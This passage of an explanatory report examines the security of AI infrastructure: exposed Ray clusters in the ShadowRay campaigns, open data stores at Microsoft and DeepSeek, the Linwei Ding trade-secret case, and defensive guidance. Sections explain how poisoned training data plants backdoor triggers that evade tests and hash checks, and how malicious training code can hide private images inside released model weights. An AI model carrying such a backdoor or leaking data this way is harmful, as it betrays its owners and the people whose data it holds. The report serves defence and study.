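# The costs of leaving security out of AI infrastructure: undetected data exposure, intellectual property leakage and model poisoning

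## What AI infrastructure holds and what security by design means

AI infrastructure is the set of data stores, training clusters, software, model storage, serving machines and suppliers that an organisation uses to build and run AI models. Like other computer systems, it attracts thieves and saboteurs, but an unusual share of its value is in a few files. The most important are the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone with a copy of the weights needs little more than suitable hardware to run the model.

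Security by design means making protection a requirement of AI infrastructure from its first design and in its default settings. The alternative is to retrofit protection to an existing system, often one that people already depend on. Security "can often be a secondary consideration" when development moves fast, according to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cyber agencies, NCSC and CISA, published with partners in November 2023. When security comes second, outsiders may read private data, rivals may obtain the model or the know-how behind it, or someone may tamper with the training so that the model misbehaves. The owner may find out months later or never, which makes the cost hard to measure and limit.

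### One model from data collection to serving

Suppose a company is building a model that reads chest X-rays. The work follows the stages in Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*, a guide for security staff and AI developers, starting with data. The company gathers scans and radiologists' reports from several hospitals and copies them into its own storage so that the training machines can read them quickly. The scans are sensitive because they record the illnesses of identifiable people. Hospital staff, image labelers, the company's data engineers, the administrators of any rented cloud storage, and anyone who obtains a leaked storage password can reach them. Public data carries a different risk. A language model learns largely from public web pages, so there is little to steal, but anyone who can edit one of those pages can change what the model learns.

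Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates, correcting labels and stripping out names. This is the company's best chance to remove private details it does not need, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later. It is also another opportunity for tampering or error, since a labeller who marks diseased lungs as healthy changes what the model learns.

For training, the company would probably download a general image model that someone else had trained and adjust it on the scans, using free software libraries such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The valuable things at this stage are the code, the settings and methods that make the training work, and a new copy of the data stored close to the processors. The company's researchers can access all of these. The people who made the downloaded model and the libraries could also gain access, because their software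 runs on the company's machines. Training software needs to read files and send data over networks, and Google points out that malicious model code could combine these two functions to send out training data or passwords.

Training runs are long and hardware fails, so the software periodically saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint. Engineers tend to think of checkpoints as temporary, but a late one is nearly the finished model. It usually contains only the numbers, with no description attached. When training ends, the engineers pick one checkpoint, usually the latest, and move it, perhaps in a new format, to a model store where applications download it. By release day, several copies of the company's main asset may exist in different places, each readable by a different group of people.

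The last stage is serving, in which an inference server holds the weights and produces the model's answers for users. Customers of an online service see only the answers, while the server's administrators can reach the weights. If the company builds the model into a scanner that it sells, every buyer has a copy of the weights. Serving also brings in new private data, because hospitals send in scans of new patients and the server may log them. NCSC and CISA advise providers to treat such logs as sensitive.

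Much of this chain lies outside the company. In *SoK*, a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate a system, from data sources and labelling to hardware, cloud providers and update channels. They add that otherwise unconnected organisations may share a supplier, so one compromise can reach all of them.

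RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights as the part most worth guarding because they condense the computing power, data and refinements of method that went into the model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. By comparison, it cited an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. RAND also considered the weights more practical to protect than the model's architecture (its structure before training). The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file, whereas the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and far more people need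 to know it.

### Three kinds of loss, and why each can be silent

A breach of confidentiality occurs when someone reads data they have no right to read. In the X-ray company's case, patients bear most of the harm, and the company cannot undo it by recovering the files. Because reading the data does not change it, the scans stay in their folder and the training run goes ahead as planned. The only trace is an entry in an access log, if the company turned logging on and kept the log.

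When a company's intellectual property leaks, the company loses exclusive possession of it. It still has its model weights and can go on selling its service, but it is no longer the only one that can. According to SecurityWeek, capable attackers can break in, copy the weights and leave without altering them, so the thief could misuse the model without anyone knowing. Know-how can leak with even less of a trace. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of the techniques that make AI systems better, notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to convey some of them.

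A model that has lost its integrity does something its owner did not intend, even if nothing has been stolen. An attacker can cause this by data poisoning, which is planting material in the training data to change how the model behaves. The hardest result to notice is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the input that triggers it. If the X-ray model reports healthy lungs whenever a certain small mark appears in the corner of the scan, and that mark appears by chance in one scan in a hundred million, a test on 10,000 ordinary scans has about one chance in ten thousand of including it. Without the mark, the model behaves like a clean one, so it scores just as well. Inspecting the file does not help much either, since according to Google the weights are too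 numerous for anyone to analyse by hand.

Two common safeguards can miss model poisoning. The first is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. NCSC and CISA advise developers to compute one as soon as training ends, so that they can detect later tampering with the weights. But if the training data was already poisoned, the hash is computed from the poisoned model and will still match it. The second safeguard is to monitor performance over time. *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, advises that a slow decline probably reflects ordinary change in the input data, while an abrupt change is more likely to mean an attack. This rule is sensible for crude sabotage, but a backdoor causes neither kind of change until its trigger appears.

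One of these three losses can also lead to another. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) reviews research on attacks that run between data and models. Poisoning a model's training data can weaken privacy by making it easier to work out whether a given person's record was in that data. Someone who copies a model by querying it can then use the copy to recover training data. However, one attack can also hinder another, as in an experiment the review cites where a backdoor made the model harder to copy.

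Dwell time is the time between a compromise and its detection, and how much it matters depends on the type of loss. While a database stands open, each further day exposes new records and gives more people a chance to read them. When someone copies a model's weights, most of the harm is done once the copying finishes, so an alarm helps only if it comes during the copying. With poisoning, dwell time may begin before the model exists, on the day a tainted item enters the dataset. Average dwell times include only compromises that were eventually detected, because an undetected compromise has no end date.

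### What the official guidance asks for

The broadest statement of security by design is CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which the agency and its partners issued in April 2023 and expanded that October. They call a product secure by design if its makers build it in a way that "reasonably protects" against intruders gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. They say manufacturers should list the likely threats before development starts and include protections against them in the product's design. Under three broader principles, manufacturers should also take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes, be open about flaws, and make security the business of top executives. The agencies apply all three principles to AI software and models, though they say some of the detailed practices may need adapting. They also acknowledge that products built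 this way will still have vulnerabilities.

Agencies from 18 countries signed the November 2023 guidelines, which are specific to AI. Contributors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. NCSC and CISA ask providers to work out at the design stage who might attack the system and what the consequences would be, and to weigh those threats alongside performance when choosing a model and its suppliers. For the X-ray company, this would mean treating the downloaded image model as untrusted code, scanning it, opening it first in an isolated environment, and giving each component only the access it needs. The agencies also place responsibility on suppliers of AI components, because users further down the chain rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks.

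The May 2025 data sheet is narrower and more technical. The NSA and its partners call for data protection "from inception", with threat modelling and privacy measures in the initial plan, and list ten practices for the rest of the system's life. Several of them amount to keeping a provenance record, a verifiable account of where data came from and whether it has changed. The organisation signs each dataset cryptographically, whoever revises it signs the revision, and the database keeps old entries instead of overwriting them. Before a training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the engineers abort the run and carry out a full audit.

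The case for starting early seems clearest for provenance. A vendor can add a login to an existing product in an update, and CISA accepts that existing products can become secure by design over several versions, but a provenance record is harder to add later. If the X-ray company starts one in its third year, it can sign the scans it holds then, but it cannot show that nobody altered them in the first two years. NCSC and CISA also say that early security prevents costly redesigns, but they give no figures.

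### One default setting

Much of the guidance concerns how a product behaves when first installed. CISA uses the term "secure by default" for products that resist common attacks out of the box, at no extra charge. Suppose the X-ray company installs a program to serve its model over a network. If the vendor ships the program without a login, anyone who finds its address can use it as soon as it goes online. If every copy ships with the same password, anyone who has read the manual can get into any installation whose owner hasn't changed it. In an alert, CISA (2023) urged manufacturers to eliminate default passwords. A secure default would be to refuse all connections until the installer has created a unique password.

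The login code could be identical in all three versions, with only the default setting different. Vendors often leave the default open because it makes their features easier to use, and publish a "hardening guide" for customers who want to close it. CISA is critical of these guides. Some are hard to find, others assume expertise that the customer lacks, and overworked IT staff have to follow the instructions for each installation, at the customer's expense, when the vendor could change the default once for everyone.

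### Whether any of it binds

The three documents are advice, and the NCSC and CISA guidelines come with a disclaimer of liability. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA "encouraged" defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the data sheet. Software companies can also sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, which commits them to a year of good-faith effort towards a set of goals but which the agency describes as "voluntary and not legally binding". More than 250 companies signed, which Cybersecurity Dive considers the programme's biggest accomplishment. The officials who led the programme then left the agency, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025).

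The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) still publishes the AI guidelines under their original date of 27 November 2023. More recently, SAFECode's *Updated guidance expands AI considerations and strengthens assessment resources* (2026) announced version 1.1 of a guide to assessing software security, which the industry group wrote with the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The new version covers AI at greater length. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI remain voluntary, while a few jurisdictions have started to turn some practices into legal requirements.

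### RAND's five security levels

"Secure" means little until someone names the attacker. The same server may be safe from a bored teenager and wide open to a foreign intelligence service. RAND's report of 2024 therefore grades the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker that it would probably stop:

- **SL1** stops amateurs.
- **SL2** stops professional criminals who act opportunistically and put in moderate effort.
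- **SL3** stops organised cybercrime groups and malicious insiders.
- **SL4** stops most routine operations by the most capable state agencies.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and averaged their estimates of which attackers could carry out which attacks. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, puts the number of distinct attack routes at 38 in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The levels cover only theft of the weights. RAND excluded the integrity of the model and the secrecy of training data, so a developer could reach a high level and still be training on poisoned data.

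In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a matching scale for know-how that covers 44 attack routes. Its two lower levels mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare.

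## How unprotected servers and storage expose data for months

Ray is a free framework for running Python programs across many machines. AI developers use it to train and run models too large for one machine, and its developer, Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as users. Until November 2025, the open-source version had no login. That does little harm on a closed network, but many owners put their Ray clusters (groups of machines that work as one) on the open internet, where intruders found them.

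### What an intruder could reach through Ray

A Ray cluster has a web dashboard and, behind it, an interface for submitting jobs. A job can be a training script or a plain system command, and the cluster ran either without checking who sent it. Many owners had set up Ray from templates that made the dashboard listen on all of the machine's network connections, including the one facing the internet. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described intruders at work in hundreds of these clusters, in a campaign the company named ShadowRay.

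Intruders could read credentials without first stealing a password, because a job runs with the cluster's own permissions. It can list the files on the machine or print its settings, where developers often keep the keys to other services. Oligo found passwords for live databases, private keys for logging in to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack, Stripe (a payment company) and Hugging Face (a site where developers share models). Many clusters ran with administrator rights. On some, the job history still showed the command intruders had used to read the file of password hashes.

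The exposure therefore extends well beyond the cluster. If the X-ray company left a database password on a training machine, an intruder could copy the password and use it weeks later to open the patient database from somewhere else. The intruder could also use the company's Hugging Face token to replace one of its published models, and everyone who downloaded that model afterwards would get the altered version.

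Most of the clusters that Oligo identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or tools for remote control. A miner uses the owner's processors to earn money for the intruder. It is relatively easy to trace because it has to report to a central server under the intruder's account name, whereas someone who only copies files leaves no public account to look up. Oligo looked up one mining account and found it ranked 148th out of 3,216 in its mining pool.

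The most repeated figure from the report, that some machines had been compromised for at least seven months, rests on indirect evidence. The first miner that Oligo noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Public scanning records showed that an internet address connected with it had been accepting connections on the relevant port since 5 September 2023. Oligo inferred that the break-in might have started then, before the flaw became public on 28 November. But an open port shows only that a break-in was possible on that date.

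### Why the scanners missed it

Companies commonly look for flaws with scanners that compare their installed software against a catalogue of known problems, usually CVE. In late 2023 researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four of them in its next release but disputed the fifth, the missing login. The catalogue lists that flaw as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and the tag "disputed", meaning the catalogue's maintainers take no position on who is right.

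Many scanners ignore disputed entries such as CVE-2023-48022, and Google's open-source vulnerability database did not list it at all when Oligo checked. A security team could therefore scan an unprotected Ray cluster, get a clean result and reasonably move on. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), a check for a widely used scanner, is dated 19 April 2024, almost five months after the flaw became public and several weeks after Oligo's report.

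Better cataloguing would have solved only part of the problem. A scanner that reads version numbers can identify software that needs upgrading, but Ray had no fixed version to upgrade to, and the danger depended on network settings that a list of installed software does not include. Google's database has since added the flaw, but its entry, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), still carried the disputed tag in August 2026.

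### The developer's case

Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run submitted code, so doing so is not a defect. According to the documentation, users should run Ray only on a controlled network and enforce security outside the cluster. Adding a login would be complicated and might break existing installations, so the company put it off to a later version, although its paid hosted clusters already had one.

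After Oligo's findings, Anyscale described the affected clusters as misconfigured and released a tool for checking them. The tool's program on the cluster lists the ports Ray is using, and a server outside the cluster tries to connect to them. Anyscale warned that a clean result did not guarantee that a cluster was closed to outside connections, since a firewall might forward a different port to Ray.

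The company was right about what its documentation said, but it said less about how people were using the product. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface, and Oligo pointed out that Ray's own deployment guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, another security vendor, told eSecurity Planet that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the immediate network by default. That would have protected owners who had never read the warning, without requiring logins on a closed network.

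A later flaw let attackers reach Ray even on a closed network. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), written for Anyscale, explains how a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's laptop if Ray was running there. The page tricked the laptop's browser, which was already inside the network boundary, into passing a command to Ray. Ray tried to refuse browser requests by checking the label browsers send to identify themselves, but Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that label. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025. In August 2026 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam acknowledges that requiring a login would have blocked this attack too.

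### The second campaign

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), two Oligo researchers, reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* on 18 November 2025 that a different group was using the same opening. Lumelsky and Elbaz thought the campaign might have been running since September 2024, 14 months earlier. The attackers first sent a small job to Ray servers across the internet, telling each one to contact an address they were watching, so they could see which servers had run the command. They then sent those servers a larger job that used Ray's own scheduler to install a miner on every machine in the cluster, and they used captured clusters to search for more. Some of the code looked as if a language model had written it.

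This group put more work into staying hidden. Its software used about 60% of a cluster's processors, so the owner's jobs could keep running, and named its processes after routine system tasks. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed the graphics processors as idle. Removing the group's accounts did not stop it for long. GitLab, where it stored its code, took its account down on 5 November, and by 10 November the code was on GitHub. When GitHub blocked that account a week later, the group opened another within two hours.

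One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say it would unpack to petabytes, which is hard to believe because the files would have to be compressed more than 4,000-fold. They also report that the attackers took database passwords, but say only that the attackers could have stolen the models on the compromised machines.

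### When Ray got a login

Three days after that report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced a login that requires every machine and user of a cluster to present a token, which is a secret string. Saglam conceded that open-source Ray had never enforced authentication on its dashboard, and said the feature would ship as "an opt-out", which would normally mean it is on unless the owner turns it off.

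Ray 2.52.0 came out on 26 November 2025, nearly two years after the flaw became public, but its login was off by default and owners had to turn it on. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated that default 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The CVE programme accepted the default as a flaw, then withdrew the entry. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it did so partly because the entry conflicted with the older one and partly because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. By the second reason, a vendor can keep an unsafe default out of the catalogue by declaring that its product belongs on a safe network.

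In August 2026 Saglam still described the login as opt-in. According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 turns it on by default for local clusters, but if the owner starts a cluster by hand and no token exists yet, Ray starts it unprotected and logs a warning. Version 2.61 is to extend the default to every cluster. According to Ray's development documentation, a cluster started by hand without a token will then fail to start unless the owner has explicitly disabled the login. Older installations don't get these defaults until someone upgrades them. The token also never expires, and Ray sends it over the network in plain text unless the owner adds encryption.

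### Counting exposed and compromised machines

Oligo's 2025 report puts the number of exposed Ray servers, meaning those a stranger could reach, at more than 230,000 in one place and "over 200,000" in another. The larger figure comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and includes some honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. It doesn't show how many servers were compromised, meaning that a stranger had entered them, and even then the stranger may not have taken any data. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they confirmed "a portion" of the total as vulnerable or compromised, but they don't say how large a portion.

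The growth is uncertain as well. The text compares the new count with a few thousand exposed servers in 2024, but a chart caption gives the increase as tenfold, which would put the earlier number at about 20,000. The one outside check on the 2024 figures is *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), a notice published on 28 March by Censys, another security company. Censys' own scans found 315 hosts with exposed Ray dashboards, while Oligo had reported thousands of servers. The two figures may be compatible if Censys counted one dashboard per cluster and Oligo counted every machine behind it, since Oligo also reported hundreds of clusters.

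Oligo's best-known damage figure, almost a billion dollars, is the estimated worth of all the machines that "might have been compromised". Oligo quoted a top rental price of $858,480 a year for one machine, and at that rate a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The figure doesn't measure damage, because the owners still had their machines and the miners were using only part of them. It also leaves out the data, which could have been worth far more, or nothing, to whoever read it.

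Oligo has a commercial interest in the claim that ordinary scanners miss flaws like this one, because it sells software that would fill that gap by monitoring programs while they run. Later accounts add less confirmation than their number suggests. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* reported Oligo's figures, and MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a standard reference on attack methods, cites only one source. The break-ins themselves seem well supported. Oligo published the intruders' commands, and Anyscale responded by helping users check their clusters, though it still disputed that Ray was at fault.

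### Two open data stores

Stored data can be exposed without anyone running a program on the owner's machines. In June 2023 researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, followed a download link that Microsoft's AI researchers had posted on GitHub. The link was meant to share some image-recognition models, but it contained a key that gave access to the entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. The key also allowed visitors to overwrite files, so a stranger could have replaced the models that other people were downloading.

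Wiz traced the link back to July 2020 and found that someone had renewed it in October 2021, with an expiry date in 2051. Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz reported it, almost three years after it first appeared, and said that no customer data had been exposed. It is harder to establish whether anyone else had looked through the backups. According to Wiz, Microsoft's cloud kept no central record of such links, and owners could trace their use only if they had already turned on logging for that storage account, which cost extra.

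The second exposure was at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, in January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming famous. Wiz found a database at two of the company's web addresses that accepted commands without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. NCSC and CISA tell providers to treat such records as sensitive. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz got in touch.

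The oldest entries in DeepSeek's exposed database were from 6 January, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the records covered about three weeks. The exposure may have been longer or shorter, because the database could have been opened to the internet before or after the first entry. Wiz's chief technologist told Reuters that the database had been so easy to find that others had probably found it too. It also gave visitors full control, so an intruder could have deleted the traces of a visit. Only records kept outside the database, such as DeepSeek's network logs, could have settled whether anyone else had got in.

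In both cases the owner learned of the problem from an outsider who chose to report it, which a thief would have had no reason to do.

### What access logs can and cannot settle

Suppose the X-ray company discovers that a store of scans has been open to the internet for 210 days. To find out what it has lost, it needs a log of who read which files, but it keeps such logs for only 30 days. The company finds no strangers in those logs, but it has no record of who read the scans during the first 180 days.

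The clean logs are only weak evidence that nobody stole the data, because they cover just one-seventh of the 210 days. If the company had put the chance of a theft at 50%, and a thief would have come once, with equal likelihood on any of those days, the clean logs should lower its estimate only to about 46%. Complete logs with nothing suspicious in them would have brought it close to zero. Without complete logs, the company cannot say which patients were affected, and it has to choose between warning all of them and warning none.

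Even complete logs can fail to expose an intruder. If a thief uses a database password copied from a Ray cluster, the log shows a normal login by the company's own application, perhaps from an unfamiliar address. An intruder with administrator rights can edit any log stored on the same machine, so the company needs a copy that cannot be changed from that machine. Ray's job history helped Oligo because it preserved the commands that intruders had submitted as jobs. But some intruders used a job only to open a live command line, and the job history would not include what they typed there. On one cluster in the 2025 campaign, such a connection stayed open for 22 hours.

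### Training data hidden inside the weights

Logs are of little use if the data leaves inside a file that the owner chose to release. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) showed in July that this can happen when a component of the training software is malicious. The paper considers places such as secure research centres, where private data must stay inside but trained models may leave after an inspection.

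In one scenario, an attacker publishes a convenient set of training tools. When someone uses them to train a model, one component copies some of the private training images into part of the model's weights. It shrinks the values so they do not disrupt training, and keeps them fixed while the rest of the model learns. The finished model works normally. The attacker never needs access to the training machines, and anyone who obtains the weights and knows where to look can recover the images. A log of outgoing traffic would show only the transfer of an approved model.

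Kim and colleagues tested this on five image classifier designs, using handwritten digits, everyday objects and celebrity faces. The recovered images were almost identical to the originals, and extraction took under a second. At the default setting, a model could hold about 146 images and lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, too little for most owners to notice. The images also survived the usual processing before release. Compressing the weights left the images recognisable, removing 30% of the weights made them lose some colour, and further training added noise but left the faces identifiable. Data hidden with an older technique, which uses the last digits of each weight, did not survive the same processing.

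The researchers also compared ten clean and ten tampered models for each set of images and concluded that ordinary statistics would not easily tell them apart. Their results support this better for the digits and faces than for the everyday objects, where the spread of the weights fell by half in the tampered models. An inspector with clean models for comparison might have noticed that drop. The researchers concede that rigorous statistical checks could work, and that rearranging the weights could stop the attacker from finding the images.

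To test whether people would catch the malicious code, the team gave it to 30 final-year software students as part of a course project. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the problem with the help of an AI code reviewer. The study's headline figure of 93.3% is unreliable because the study uses it in different places for the share of students who failed to detect the code, who ran it without examining it, and who submitted the finished model. By the team's own counts, 29 of the 30 students (about 97%) missed the malicious code. Professional engineers might do better, since the students knew little about deep learning and their marks depended mainly on how well the model performed.

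The method also works only if the weights leave the company. The X-ray company would be at risk if it sold scanners with the model inside, but much less so if customers could only send in scans and receive answers. The amount of data the method can leak is also limited. The test images were only 64 pixels square, and 146 of them in colour contain about 1.8 million numbers, less than half of one uncompressed X-ray measuring 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Passwords and short patient records would need far less space, although Kim and colleagues tested only images.

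## How intellectual property leaks through staff, suppliers and the product itself

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its AI data centres, and gave him access to the confidential documents he needed for his work. In 2022 and 2023 he copied more than a thousand of them to a personal account. A login would not have stopped him, because he was allowed to see the documents. Know-how can also leak through a supplier that holds a copy of it, or through the product itself, because a rival can buy a model's answers and train another model on them.

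### Fourteen thousand pages

Ding's uploads began on 21 May 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*, which announced the first indictment in March 2024. The Wire China, which covered the trial, reported that he started by turning 129 of his work notes into PDFs and putting them in a personal Google account. That same month he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up looking for a chief technology officer. Rongshu offered him the job in June. By the end of July, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

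Ding flew to China in late October 2022 and stayed until the following March, meeting investors on Rongshu's behalf while Google still employed him. The indictment dates his last upload to 2 May 2023, but the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*, which summarises the trial evidence, dates the end of the copying to April. By 30 May he had founded a company, Zhisuan, to build software that makes thousands of AI chips work together. He presented it to investors in Beijing on 24 November. A Zhisuan document mentioned Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

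The documents described Google's AI infrastructure: its own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that joins all of these into a supercomputer. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* raised that to more than 1,000 in February 2025. The final count was 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government argued that 105 of these documents, about 2,400 pages, contained trade secrets.

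### Why Google's monitoring missed the copying

Google's security staff testified that one system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. Ding evaded this monitoring by pasting text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, exporting the notes as PDFs and uploading those. Matt Linton of Google's security team told the court that the pasting removed details the company's monitoring tool relied on, such as who had written a document and which internal folder it came from.

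The uploads were still in the logs, but 129 files among six million daily events is about one in 46,500. Google could have written a rule to catch unlabelled PDFs as well, but if it wrongly flagged one event in 10,000, investigators would have had 600 false alarms to clear every day. A limit on the volume of outgoing data would not have worked either. At a megabyte a page, 14,000 pages come to 14 gigabytes over a year, too little to trigger a cap designed to stop someone copying a leading model's weights, which fill terabytes.

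Another clue was in Google's badge and network records rather than the content of the files. While Ding was in China in December 2023, he had his intern swipe his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work, while his laptop was connecting from a Chinese internet address. Google had both records but did not compare them. That comparison seems easy to automate, though it would have revealed only a secret trip, and only after the copying was over.

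Google nearly found out that same month. Its security team noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with information about other employees, and suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case. Ding resigned on 26 December. According to the Justice Department, he had downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks earlier, which must have been after he signed the statement.

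On the night of 28 December, someone outside Google told the company about the presentation in Beijing, 586 days after Ding's first upload. Google suspended his access within about an hour. The next morning he came to the campus and deleted thousands of PDFs from his work laptop, which Google locked remotely half an hour later. According to trial testimony, Google had looked into Ding once and cleared him before it learned of the theft from the tip, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting it.

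The logs became useful once investigators knew whose records to read. The investigators quickly found the uploads, and Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, two days before Ding was due to fly back to Beijing. The X-ray company in the example of the open store of scans was in a worse position because most of its records no longer existed.

### Whether the documents were trade secrets

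In US law, a trade secret is information that its owner keeps secret and takes reasonable steps to protect, and that is valuable because others don't have it. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that the 105 documents met none of these conditions. She argued that Google had published much of the technology in patents and had marked even a cartoon "Confidential". She also argued that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent building the system, and that a single document was like one piece of a large puzzle.

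The defence's expert witness, Steve Novak, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate all or part of Google's system from the documents. Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them to his account. His lawyers described them as personal notes that helped him remember his work.

The prosecution relied heavily on timing. It told the jury that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for less than three hours, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

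Novak's point was probably the defence's best, but a secret can be valuable without enabling anyone to rebuild a whole data centre, because an engineer who knows which of several designs worked can skip the others. The claim that the secrets were worthless was also hard to reconcile with Ding's pitch to investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The condition about reasonable protection gives a company another reason to take security seriously. If the X-ray company left its training methods in a folder that every contractor could open, and an engineer took them to a competitor, the engineer's lawyer could argue that the company had never treated them as secret, and the company could lose its legal remedy.

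Copying files also leaves evidence that memorising them does not. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal library had confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. He was partly right, because US law lets people take their general skills to a new employer, but it still protects a trade secret that someone has memorised. If Ding had memorised a few key designs instead of copying 1,255 documents, Google would have had no uploads to find, and prosecutors would have had a much harder case.

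### What became of the case

Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June 2026, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Economic espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out the seven economic espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judge wrote that Ding had merely formed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, which was months after the uploads ended.

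On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts his fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000.

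Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and three companies linked to that programme. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI owed nothing to stolen trade secrets.

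Google's loss is still unclear. It kept its designs, and the trial produced no evidence that a competitor had read them. But the files were stored in a personal account for more than a year and then on a personal computer, and nobody can rule out other copies.

### A tampered library and a data supplier

Mercor, a San Francisco company that investors valued at $10 billion in 2025, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. To do this, Mercor has to know some of what each customer wants its models to learn. A thief who gets into Mercor might therefore learn about several competing developers without breaking into any of them.

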